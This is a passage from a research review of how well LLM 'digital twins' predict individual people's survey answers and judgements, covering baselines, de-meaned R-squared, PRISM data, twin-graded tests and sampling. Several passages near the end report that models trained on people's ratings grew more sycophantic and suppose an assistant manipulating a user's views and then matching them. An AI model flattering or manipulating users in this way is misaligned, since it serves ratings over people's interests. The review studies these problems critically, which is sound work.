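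Selecting relevant answers is another option. In the Dutch study, adding relevant earlier answers to a profile raised exact matches by about one percentage point with all three models. The gain is small but reasonably secure, since it comes from 500 people and more than 100,000 predictions. It made little difference whether the software found the answers by shared words or by similar meaning. Zhang and Ma found that for predicting personality answers, a selection of closely related questions worked almost as well as the full history.

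The evidence that more elaborate profiles help is weaker. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a language model sort each person's answers into three parts covering who the person is, how they make decisions and what they value. For 100 people from Twin-2K-500, predictions from this profile were 1.27 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the full transcript on one small GPT-5.4 model, and 1.19 points more accurate on another. Most of the gain came from the part on what people value, and it was mainly in predictions of what they would buy. Letting the language model speculate more freely about the person brought no significant improvement.

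Even this gain depends on how the average is weighted. The 40 purchase questions make up a third of the items that Ye and colleagues scored. When they counted purchases as one task among 17, as the original study does, the advantage over the transcript remained significant for only one of the two models.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, went further and reduced the survey history to the answers that improved predictions of purchases. Their software identified these answers using 20 people's decisions about 20 products. It selected seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote rules for when each should count. The researchers then tested the result on 30 other people and 20 other products.

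Accuracy against people's first answers rose from 57.3% with the full transcript to 62.3% with the short version, and accuracy against their repeated answers rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. Three other models given the full transcript, one of them larger, did not clearly beat the short version. Both waves contain the same 30 people and the same products, so the second does not independently confirm the advantage. The method also needs other people's answers to similar questions before it can choose what to keep. The choice was between buying and not buying, and 62.6% is still far below the 85.0% of decisions that participants repeated.

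## How much of a twin's accuracy is about the particular person?

People give the same answers to many survey questions, so a method can predict someone's answers fairly well without any information about them. In the study by Park and colleagues, always choosing the sample's most common answer matched 59.3% of participants' survey answers. The best prompted twins, which had each person's interview and survey answers, matched 72.8%. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that predicting the average answer for everybody scored higher than the language model in all four other datasets it examined. The models' predictions did contain some information about the particular individuals, but not much.

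### What normalized accuracy leaves out

Dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest agreement gives the twin full credit for answers that could be guessed without knowing the person. In the interview study, always choosing the most common answer has a normalized accuracy of 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5), and random guessing has 44%. The best prompted twin's 92% therefore doesn't show that it captured nearly everything individual about its subject.

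A better scale would run from the score for always guessing the most common answer to the score for people's consistency with their own answers. Those scores are 20.2 percentage points apart, and the best prompted twin covers 13.5 of those points, or 67%.

| Method | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
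| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview twin | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey twin | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Qwen model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column also shows differences between models more clearly than normalized accuracy does. Interview twins running on the older GPT-4o matched 65.6% of answers, which is 31% of the distance, while those running on Claude Opus 5.5 covered 50% of the distance. Their normalized accuracies were 83% and 87%.

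Park and colleagues report a normalized accuracy of 0.88 for the interview twins, rather than 0.87. Small differences like this can arise from calculating the ratio for each person and then averaging. But that method makes the same raw accuracy look better for people who answer carelessly. A twin that matches 60% of someone's answers scores 100% if the person repeats 60% of them, but only 67% if the person repeats 90%.

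A twin that always predicts someone's usual answer can have a normalized accuracy above 100%, because test-retest agreement isn't a true maximum. The share of the distance covered can also exceed 100%, because it too treats people's own consistency as the upper limit.

The most-common-answer baseline shows how much of a twin's score requires no knowledge of the person. It can do this even though it uses the sample's answers, which the twins never saw and nobody would have in advance. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their Dutch study because the twins hadn't seen those answers. Park and colleagues also tried a baseline that a researcher could have used before interviewing anyone, the most common answers from the public 2022 General Social Survey. These matched 56.3% of answers on the 132 questions available for the comparison.

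Partial credit for near misses makes high scores even easier to get. If people's answers are spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint gives an accuracy of 75%, because the average answer is a quarter of the scale's length from the midpoint. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested on new questions scored 74.8% by this measure. Real answers are rarely spread so evenly, but the example shows that such a score is, by itself, weak evidence that a twin captures the particular person.

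For Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original scoring and added an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer from the average of other people's answers to the same question. To keep people's own answers out of their predictions, they split the participants into five groups and calculated the averages for each group from the other four. The baseline scored 75.6% and the twins 72.7%, while people's own repeated answers scored 81.6%. Dividing by that 81.6% gives normalized accuracies of 93% for the baseline and 89% for the twins. The twins could therefore reach the high normalized accuracy reported in the original study while predicting less accurately than the item averages.

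### The parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues divided each answer into several parts to find out what the twins had learned about individuals. Suppose Daniel and Tom take a survey along with many other people and rate three statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree): "Children should look after ageing parents," "The government should pay for nursing homes," and "I would take medical advice from an AI."

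| Person | Statement | Answer | Item mean | Deviation | Stable signal | Noise | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Ageing parents | 95 | 60 | +35 | +30 | +5 | +10 | +20 |
| Daniel | Nursing homes | 55 | 70 | −15 | −10 | −5 | +10 | −20 |
| Daniel | AI advice | 60 | 40 | +20 | +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Tom | Ageing parents | 45 | 60 | −15 | −20 | +5 | −10 | −10 |
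| Tom | Nursing homes | 70 | 70 | 0 | +10 | −10 | −10 | +20 |
| Tom | AI advice | 25 | 40 | −15 | −20 | +5 | −10 | −10 |

The item mean is the average answer to a statement and is the same for everybody. A person's deviation is their answer minus that average. It consists of stable signal, which would remain if the person answered again on another day, and noise, which would not. Tom's answer about nursing homes matches the average exactly, but only because noise offset his usual support for public funding.

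The stable signal itself has two parts, the person signal and the person-by-item signal. The person signal is someone's average stable deviation across all the statements. Daniel's is +10 because he tends to give higher ratings than other people. The person-by-item signal is what remains after subtracting the person signal, and it reflects his view of a particular statement. Based on his person signal, you would expect Daniel to rate public funding for nursing homes 10 points above average, but he usually rates it 10 points below, so his person-by-item signal for that statement is −20.

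Researchers need many people to answer the same questions twice before they can estimate how much of the variation comes from each of these parts.

If a model predicted 60, 70 and 40 for both brothers, its average error would be 16.7 points and its accuracy 83%, even though it would not have distinguished Daniel from Tom.

De-meaned R-squared removes the credit for knowing the averages. The tester subtracts the item mean from each real answer and from each prediction, calculates the correlation between the two sets of deviations over all people and questions, and squares it:

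de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

The result is the share, from 0% to 100%, of the variation in people's deviations that the predictions can account for. A model that predicted the item mean for everyone would score 0%, because its predicted deviations would all be zero. Squaring makes the numbers look small, since a correlation of 0.2 becomes 4%. The measure does not depend on the overall size of the predicted deviations, so a twin that predicted every deviation at exactly half its real size would still score 100%.

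### How little the twins knew about individuals

Ahn and colleagues applied both measures to predictions from earlier studies on four datasets. The first two were Twin-2K-500 and the later test of the same people on 19 new studies. The third was the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, with predictions from GPT-3. The fourth was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Its developers had trained a Qwen model on 170 of the experiments, and Ahn and colleagues scored the model on the other 40. Because the scoring rules differ, accuracies are comparable only within a row.

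| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19-study test | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Trained Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

GPT-3, the oldest model, has the highest de-meaned R-squared, so the choice of questions must matter a great deal. The election data covered only four questions. GPT-3 accounted for 21% of the variation in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, but almost none in their patriotism.

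The twins' predictions contained a small but real amount of information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions in the 19-study test to other participants in the same study, de-meaned R-squared fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 reassignments.

Noise in people's answers only partly explains the twins' low scores in Twin-2K-500. Participants had answered 49 suitable questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variation in their deviations, and the rest was noise. A twin could therefore be expected to score at most 61.2%, and the twins' 5.3% was about 9% of that maximum. The real maximum is somewhat lower if some participants remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

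Most of the stable signal was specific to how a person answered a particular question. This person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and person signal, which is consistent across questions, accounted for only 6.4. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, nearly six times as much as the twins did with hundreds of the participants' other answers.

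This matters for an assistant because requests are usually about specific topics. An assistant can't infer Daniel's views on nursing homes from his tendency to agree with statements. An assistant tuned to satisfy a twin that mostly predicts averages would give him roughly what it gives everybody else.

The estimate for the 19-study test is less certain, because participants answered those questions only once. Ahn and colleagues assumed that the answers were as stable as in Twin-2K-500 and estimated that the twins recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal. If only 30% of the variation were stable, the same predictions would have recovered about a quarter of the signal.

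### Richer material, other models and more training

More information about a person improved GPT-4.1's predictions in the 19-study test. Its de-meaned R-squared rose from 0.1% with no information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full survey history. The twins were hardly more accurate than the demographic simulation, so accuracy barely reflected what they gained from the survey history. But the twins still missed most of the stable signal. GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models scored between 2.2% and 3.4%, and instructions to reason step by step did not raise GPT-4.1's best score.

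To test how much more the survey histories could predict, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method that assigns a weight to each piece of information. For each question, they fitted the weights using other participants' survey histories and answers. The method's de-meaned R-squared was 9.0% in the 19-study test and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as high as the twins'. The histories therefore contained useful information that the language models did not use.

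In Twin-2K-500, ridge regression reached only about a quarter of the 61.2% maximum, even though it could use other people's answers to each question. Much of what made people's answers distinctive may have been missing from their survey histories, although a different method might have found more.

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) reduced the person-by-item signal that twins recovered in both comparisons that Ahn and colleagues analysed. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. On the new questions, the fine-tuned twins recovered only 1.7 percentage points of this signal, down from 4.3. A test that checks only whether twins' answers vary as much as people's would not have detected this loss, because the spread of the twins' predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread of people's answers, which made them look more realistic as a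 group. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini recovered 0.5 points, down from 5.7.

Training raised Qwen's accuracy in the interview study, but the model learned from answers to the same questions it later had to predict. The SocSci210 results suggest that this explains much of the difference. One version of the SocSci210 model had a de-meaned R-squared of 7.6% on experiments it had trained on and 0.7% on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.5% and 1.8%. An assistant will often face requests for which no such training data exist, so the results on new experiments are more relevant to individual alignment.

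### Do twins resemble their subjects or the model's default?

Ahn and colleagues discuss the 2024 version of the interview study. The 2026 revision adds a test, based on one by Peng and colleagues, of whether a twin's answers are closer to its subject's answers or to those of a generic simulation, which is the same model given no information about the person. If a twin agrees with the generic simulation more often than with its subject, the material about the subject has made too little difference.

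In this test of 200 participants, who agreed with their own earlier answers 80% of the time, twins built from interviews and surveys agreed more often with their subjects (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Demographic simulations failed because they agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with their subjects only 61%.

This is good evidence that detailed material moved the twins away from the model's default and towards their own subjects. The test is fairly demanding, because people's inconsistency makes it harder for a twin to match its subject. In the 19-study test, by contrast, the twins stayed closer to the generic model than to their subjects, but that test measured distances along a scale rather than exact matches.

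The result does not show how much of the 73% depended on knowing the person. When the generic simulation gave the same answer as the twin, a match could have come from the model's default. The percentages imply only that the twins matched their subjects and differed from the generic simulation on between 9% and 36% of answers. Publishing the exact figure would make the test more informative.

Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping by checking whether a twin agreed more often with its subject or with a demographic prediction, simulated from only the subject's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on people's short self-descriptions agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. The combined twins agreed more often with the person, but by only 3.6 points (plausible range 1.1 to 6.1), so they resembled the demographic prediction almost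 as much as they resembled the person. Some of that resemblance is harmless, because the demographic prediction is right about 60% of the time.

### Why one study reports 0.64 and another 0.20

In the revised interview study, the correlation between the combined twins' answers and people's own answers was 0.64 on questions with ordered options and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions, compared with an average of 0.20 in the 19-study test. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

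The two teams calculated different types of correlation. Park and colleagues report latent correlations, which estimate how closely the opinions of twins and people are related, on the assumption that a continuous opinion lies behind each answer. This usually gives a higher number than an ordinary correlation, which loses information when opinions have to fit into a few categories. For a yes-or-no question on which people and twins both split evenly, a latent correlation of 0.76 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.55, and an ordinary correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a latent correlation of only about 0.31. This difference therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

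Park and colleagues also report correlations corrected for inconsistency, 0.74 and 0.82. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of how consistently people and twins repeat their answers. People's repeated answers to the ordered questions correlated at 0.76, and 0.64 divided by the square root of 0.76 is 0.73. The twins' slight inconsistency accounts for the difference between 0.73 and 0.74. If the new questions in the 19-study test were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500, a similar correction would raise that test's correlation from 0.20 to only about 0.25.

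The meaning of a correlation also depends on whether it is calculated across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, and they point out that the 2024 interview study calculated its correlation across questions for each person. The second method gives a twin credit for predicting which questions tend to get high answers from everybody. When Ahn and colleagues calculated correlations across questions in the 19-study data, the average was 0.35 for the twins and 0.42 for a baseline that predicted each question's mean answer for everyone.

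The main text of the 2026 revision does not say whether the 0.64 compares people on each question separately or combines questions. If it combines them, knowledge of the average answers could have raised it. Figures are often low when researchers compare people on one question at a time. Ahn and colleagues cite a median correlation of 0.028 from the study by Wang and colleagues, and averages between 0.08 and 0.29 from a 2026 study by Ana Stojanov.

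Some of the interview twins' correlations compare people directly, and they fall on both sides of 0.20, at 0.56 for personality traits and 0.11 for the economic games. Both figures come from the same people and the same model, so how well a twin distinguishes between people seems to depend heavily on what it is predicting.

The choice of model may matter too. Changing the model did not help in the 19-study test, but that test did not include Claude Opus 5.5.

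The best-supported explanation is how closely the material about a person relates to the questions. The combined twins in the interview study had the person's other answers to the same survey. The 19 new studies dealt with subjects that the survey histories covered less, such as hiring algorithms and online advertising.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500, where the participants, model and survey histories were the same throughout. On ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, the twins recovered person-by-item signal amounting to 13.4 percentage points of the variation in deviations, compared with 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. The stable person-by-item signal in people's answers was 55.7 points on the policy questions and 49.7 points on the others, so the twins recovered roughly a quarter of it on policies and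 less than 1% elsewhere.

Participants also estimated how many other Americans supported each of the same ten policies, and the twins recovered only 1.5 points on those estimates. The difference could arise because party and ideology predict which policies someone supports better than how popular she thinks they are, although the two sets of questions also used different answer scales. In the 19-study test, correlations were lower on political questions than on others, so a political subject isn't enough to make someone easy to predict, and the material about her must also contain something relevant to the question.

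Researchers have tested these explanations only in part. Peng and colleagues compared models on the same questions, but the evidence on relevance comes from comparing different questions, which may also differ in other ways. Ahn and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the survey histories lacked the needed information or the model failed to use it. A direct test would run the same model on both sets of questions and calculate the same correlation for each. Neither team has scored its twins on the other's questions.

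### What a fair benchmark would report

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that present language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline. One of the six was the 2024 version of the interview study. Its 2026 revision includes the score from predicting the most common answer.

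A benchmark for individual alignment should report raw accuracy alongside the scores of four baselines: the most common answer or the item mean, the same model with no information about the person, the same model with only demographics, and the person's own answers from another day. Testers should calculate the averages from other participants, as Ahn and colleagues did, or take them from older public data. Readers can calculate normalized accuracy from these scores.

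The benchmark also needs a measure that twins can't score higher on just by knowing the average answers. Correlations across people, calculated for each question, show which questions the twins can distinguish people on. De-meaned R-squared summarises the whole test in one number, and having participants answer the same questions again shows how high that number could go. Shuffling the twins among the participants is an easy check, because a score that reflects individuals should fall to almost zero. Testers should also report the average error, since correlations ignore the size of errors.

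Many questions about AI systems, such as which of four replies a user prefers, have answers that don't fall on a scale and so can't be meaningfully averaged. A twin can instead give a probability for each option. Park and colleagues had twins of 200 participants do this and graded them with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. They compared the result with the score from using the sample's overall proportions as the probabilities, so a twin gets credit only if it predicts better than those proportions do.

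Evaluations should also report accuracy separately by how closely each question relates to the material the twin received, and by whether the person gave the most common answer. Suppose 80% of users want a clear recommendation from an assistant and the rest want to see the options. A twin that always predicts that the user wants a recommendation will be correct for 80% of users, but separate scores would show 100% accuracy for the majority and 0% for everyone else.

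## Can survey answers show whether an assistant serves someone well?

Survey answers can show whether a model predicts what someone says they believe. To serve that person well, an assistant must also fit what they choose and how they want it to act for them, which can differ from their stated beliefs. Most tests of digital twins so far have concerned what people say about themselves.

Suppose a survey asks Tom whether his father would be safer in a nursing home. Tom answers yes, and his assistant predicts this correctly. A week later, Tom asks it to draft an email to his father about the future, and the assistant relies on its prediction to write one urging his father to move. But Tom cares most about what his father would choose, so he wanted the email to ask him what he'd like to do. The assistant would get full marks on the survey test for the same prediction that led it to act against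 Tom's wishes. Tom's choice could also differ from his opinion. He might think the nursing home is safer but pay for a carer at home because his father wants to stay there.

Park and colleagues' digital twins predicted people's survey answers fairly well, but predicted their choices in games played for money no better than the sample average did.

Information about someone's preferences can even make an answer worse. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked about a cat while the assistant's memory held a real but unrelated preference that included words such as "lively", "reunion" and "many people". These words had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the memory, but became much more likely with it.

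### People's judgements of AI responses

Some datasets test personalisation using the values people report in surveys. The largest example is the World Values Survey data that Jiang and colleagues adapted, which cover 93,279 people with about 242 statements each. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide matched 65.0% of people's choices, slightly more than the 63.5% GPT-4o matched when given 200 statements about the person. Taking the majority view of the respondents with the most similar answers matched 73.7%. The data therefore contain a good deal of information about individuals that GPT-4o did not use. But nobody in the survey judged an AI response, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict people's stated beliefs.

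*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people said they wanted from AI and how they rated its responses. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described in their own words how an AI should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. Each then held about six conversations, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The dataset covers 21 models and 8,011 conversations, and links every rating to the person who gave it.

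People disagreed about how important it is for an AI to reflect their values, rating it 54 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 26. The average ratings for factual, well-written and helpful responses were between 86 and 89. If someone doesn't want an assistant to reflect their values, its ability to predict their political opinions is weak evidence of how well it serves them.

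Even people's descriptions of their ideal assistant have limits as ground truth. The descriptions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) average 40 words, and the paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news or a participant's experience with AI may have influenced.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 of these participants said mattered to them with how they rated answers. Length, which the survey had not asked about, was one of the strongest influences on ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in the same conversation scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after accounting for the model and other features. Participants who prioritized a quality did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on a simple measure of it, such as a count of numbers and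 names for factual content. But they tended to prefer models that other participants considered strong on that quality. Their priorities therefore had some connection with their ratings, and the weak result for individual answers may partly reflect crude measures.

Participants' specific requests in earlier conversations predicted how much weight they gave length in later ratings, but their ranking of general priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

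None of this helped much in predicting which of two responses someone would rate higher. A model built from everybody's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The best personal information added only 0.13 percentage points, and the importance ratings added nothing detectable. A better model of everybody's ratings, without personal information, added 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they valued length. But when they estimated each person's tastes separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even when they built stable differences into the data. Six conversations can therefore show that people differ without reliably showing what a particular person prefers.

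In PRISM-X, too, personal information added little at best. After a single response from each model, Kirk and colleagues found that participants preferred the model trained on their own earlier ratings in 31.8% of trials, the one trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, the generic model in 22.0%, and the one with a description of them in its instructions in 17.7%. The advantage of individual over pooled ratings was too small to be certain. The description seems to have made participants less likely to choose a model, in large part because its answers were shorter. The models were small and the instructions had not been optimised, so a leading assistant might make better use of the same description.

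Other data suggest larger differences between people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The average correlation between individual rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 with one common ranking method and 0.43 with another. Such different results from the same users suggest that noise explains part of the disagreement between individual and overall rankings, so 0.04 probably overstates how much tastes differ.

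He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected more judgements from far fewer people. They asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of AI responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task. The team held back 60 of these to test a language model's predictions and gave the model up to eight examples from the other 40. Adding the examples improved its predictions by up to 9.9 percentage points. The largest gains came from including the annotators' explanations, which they gave while watching a replay of their work. Including records of how they moved through the interface often made predictions worse. The model was least accurate for annotators who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the others, much as the Dutch personas did worst with people who gave rare answers.

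People can express a preference by choosing between responses only if the responses differ in that respect. Someone who tells an assistant about a bereavement may want religious comfort, but can't choose it if every response is secular. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 models. In English, the models' responses covered only 41% of the preferences people expressed. When a model generated four responses independently, the set included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

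The team used that method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and participants explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people reacted to the same responses. These records are more useful than a list of someone's political opinions for testing how an assistant behaves towards that person.

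### When a twin grades the assistant

When a twin takes Tom's place as judge, its mistakes distort the assistants' scores, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions about what Tom wants, such as whether an email to his father should mention money. His digital twin gives Tom's real answer 75% of the time. One assistant is right 90% of the time and another 70% of the time, and neither assistant's mistakes are related to the twin's.

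Out of 100 questions, the better assistant is right about 90, and the twin agrees on 67.5 of them on average. It is wrong about the other ten, but the twin is also wrong about 2.5 of those. Because there are only two possible answers, the twin and the assistant then give the same wrong answer, and the twin marks it correct. The assistant's score is 67.5 + 2.5, or 70%. The weaker assistant scores 52.5 + 7.5, or 60%. If *t* is the twin's accuracy and *a* the assistant's, the general formula is:

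score = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *a*)

The real gap of 20 points has shrunk to 10, and even a perfect assistant would score only 75%. The better assistant still scores higher on average, but the tester needs roughly four to six times as many questions to detect the difference just as reliably, depending on whether both assistants answer the same ones. A tester who knows the twin's accuracy can work backward to the real scores, but measuring that accuracy requires Tom's own answers to similar questions. The accuracy figure must count only exact matches, with no partial credit for near misses.

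This calculation fails if the twin and the assistant tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if both run on the same model. Suppose the weaker assistant makes all the twin's mistakes, plus five more, on 100 questions. The twin then disagrees with it only on those five, so the assistant scores 95% even though it is right 70% of the time.

| Assistant's real accuracy | Score with unrelated mistakes | Score with the greatest possible overlap |
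|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 85% |
| 70% | 60% | 95% |

The better assistant can't score above 85%, because at least 15 of its correct answers differ from the twin's. The two assistants can score the same even if the weaker one shares only some of the twin's mistakes. If it shares half of them and the better assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the twin's, both score 70%.

Using a different model for the twin reduces this risk but does not remove it. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from different developers and still tended towards the same values. Ahn and colleagues found that twins recover little of what is distinctive about a person. Many of a twin's mistakes therefore probably occur where the person disagrees with the majority. An assistant that treats everyone as average will fail in the same places, even if it runs on a different model, and the twin will mark those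 failures as correct.

A simulated judge can also be swayed by things unrelated to the person, such as the order in which options are listed. When the simulated users in PRISM-X ranked conversations they had held themselves, they rated the model listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last as best in 7.2%. For real participants, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, which keeps this bias from favouring one model overall, but the bias still makes individual judgements unreliable.

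If the twin also plays the user, the assistant has a different conversation than it would with the real person. The simulated users often raised standard policy debates, such as universal basic income, while only real people raised certain sensitive subjects, including abortion and immigration to the UK. The simulated users also agreed with and praised the assistant far more, averaging 3.4 on a ten-point scale of such behaviour, compared with 1.2 for real people. The assistants in turn gave simulated users more opinionated and more sycophantic responses. Such a test could therefore misjudge how an assistant treats Tom even before the twin gives its verdict.

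How serious this is depends on the task. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made AI agents look worse than they were on difficult retail tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result from 909 conversations between people and AI assistants about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. When simulated users had a profile of the person's background and writing style, the rank correlation between their ratings and human ratings reached 0.7. This correlation makes them useful for comparing assistants on these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about personal decisions such as Tom's, where two reasonable users may want opposite things.

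### When people change their minds

Daniel believes that families should look after their own, and his assistant helps him arrange to care for his father at home. Six months later, exhausted, he may decide he was wrong. Or he may keep the belief but wish the assistant had told him how hard it would be. A test against his original survey answers would count the assistant's help as a success either way.

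*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people to evaluate an assistant's output immediately and again after they have seen the consequences. Its browser-based system detects conversations that may affect a real decision and prompts the user to reconsider them at later points. In a two-week trial with eight participants, early and late evaluations differed. The trial shows that the method can detect changes but was far too small to show how common they are.

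Some survey answers stay accurate longer than others. Most PRISM-X participants stood by their two-year-old descriptions of how an AI should behave, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. The only theme that became significantly more common was a desire for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. Opinions on current events can change much faster. For example, Pew Research Center's digital twins of Republicans missed the fall in support for Trump. Testers should therefore date each answer and repeat the questions whose answers are most likely to change.

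People may also reward things that they would reject on reflection. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings increased the models' sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants' preference ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each additional point of sycophancy, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length and other traits. The 2024 PRISM paper had already warned that preferences can conflict with a person's own interests, because people may be short-sighted or lack information. Judgements of AI responses are closer than opinion surveys to what people want from an assistant, but they can also conflict with people's interests.

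Later judgements are not necessarily better than earlier ones. An assistant could persuade Daniel to change his view and then match the new one perfectly. A test that used only his latest answers would reward it for manipulating him. Testers could compare him with similar people who did not use the assistant, or show him his earlier answer and ask whether he endorses the change and why. Even then, they would only have his view on another day, and no survey can directly record what he would conclude with full information and unlimited time to think.

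### Is a survey test at least necessary?

The case for a survey test is that assistants often have to act on matters the user hasn't mentioned. If Daniel asks for help planning next year, the assistant has to decide whether to assume that his father will live with him. If it can't predict his answer to a direct question about caring for parents, it will probably handle this request badly. Failures are also easy to interpret, because the person's answer is on record and researchers can ask again to check how consistent the person is. On this view, failing the test is a reason not to trust an assistant with such tasks, but an assistant that passes has only earned further testing.

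However, an assistant doesn't need to predict opinions if it can ask or follow instructions. It can serve Tom well by setting out the options and their costs, without knowing what he thinks about nursing homes. Many requests, such as correcting a spreadsheet, don't depend on the user's opinions. Developers who optimise for survey scores might also produce an assistant that tells people what they already believe, or acts on guesses they never wanted it to make. PRISM-X participants rated methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history at 52.5 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 74.2 for personalisation based on their explicit judgements and stated preferences.

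The argument that the test is necessary therefore holds only when an assistant must act on someone's views without asking them. Even then, a tester should choose questions close to the task, since a good score on unrelated political questions is weak evidence of how well the assistant would handle family decisions.

For most other purposes, testing the assistant's behaviour directly is better. A tester could ask Tom whether he wants a recommendation or a list of options, and how long an answer should be. Tom would then choose between unlabelled responses to his own requests, and the tester would hold back some of these choices for scoring. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend asking about length and other visible features, then checking the answers against held-out choices. The test would need many more than six conversations per person, and Tom should repeat some of his choices after he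 has lived with the results.

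## Whom do these samples represent, and whom do they miss?

A tester needs only Tom's answers to find out whether an assistant suits Tom, but a claim that a method works for people in general depends on who took part in the study. The two largest American studies built to test twins used volunteers. Pew invited people to its panel at random, but most never joined. Both approaches miss people who may differ from the participants in ways that matter when testing an assistant.

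### Quota samples and probability panels

Researchers build a quota sample by setting targets for a few attributes, such as age, race and education. A recruitment firm then accepts volunteers until the totals roughly match the population. For a probability panel, researchers draw people or addresses at random from a list that covers almost everyone, and only people who are invited can join.

Suppose a firm needs one more white man in his fifties with a college degree. Tom fits, but he would never discuss his debts with a machine, so he ignores the advertisement. Another man who fits is happy to talk and takes the place. The sample has the right totals for age, race and education, but one fewer person who is wary of machines. If this happens often enough, the sample will include almost no such people, and quotas on age or race can't correct that.

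Random selection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can refuse. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, point out that researchers who run a probability panel know each address's chance of selection, but not the chance that the person they select will join. They can still count the refusals because they know whom they invited, while researchers who recruit volunteers often can't tell how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

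### Who joined the twin studies

The recruitment firm Bovitz found participants for Park and colleagues through an online panel that anyone can join. Bovitz set quotas for age, gender, region, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and party.

| Group | Target | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 35.0% | 41.3% |
| Democrats | 27.0% | 35.3% |
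| Republicans | 27.0% | 26.4% |
| From the South | 38.0% | 30.2% |
| Women | 50.9% | 56.4% |
| Aged 65 or over | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Black | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Hispanic | 18.4% | 16.9% |

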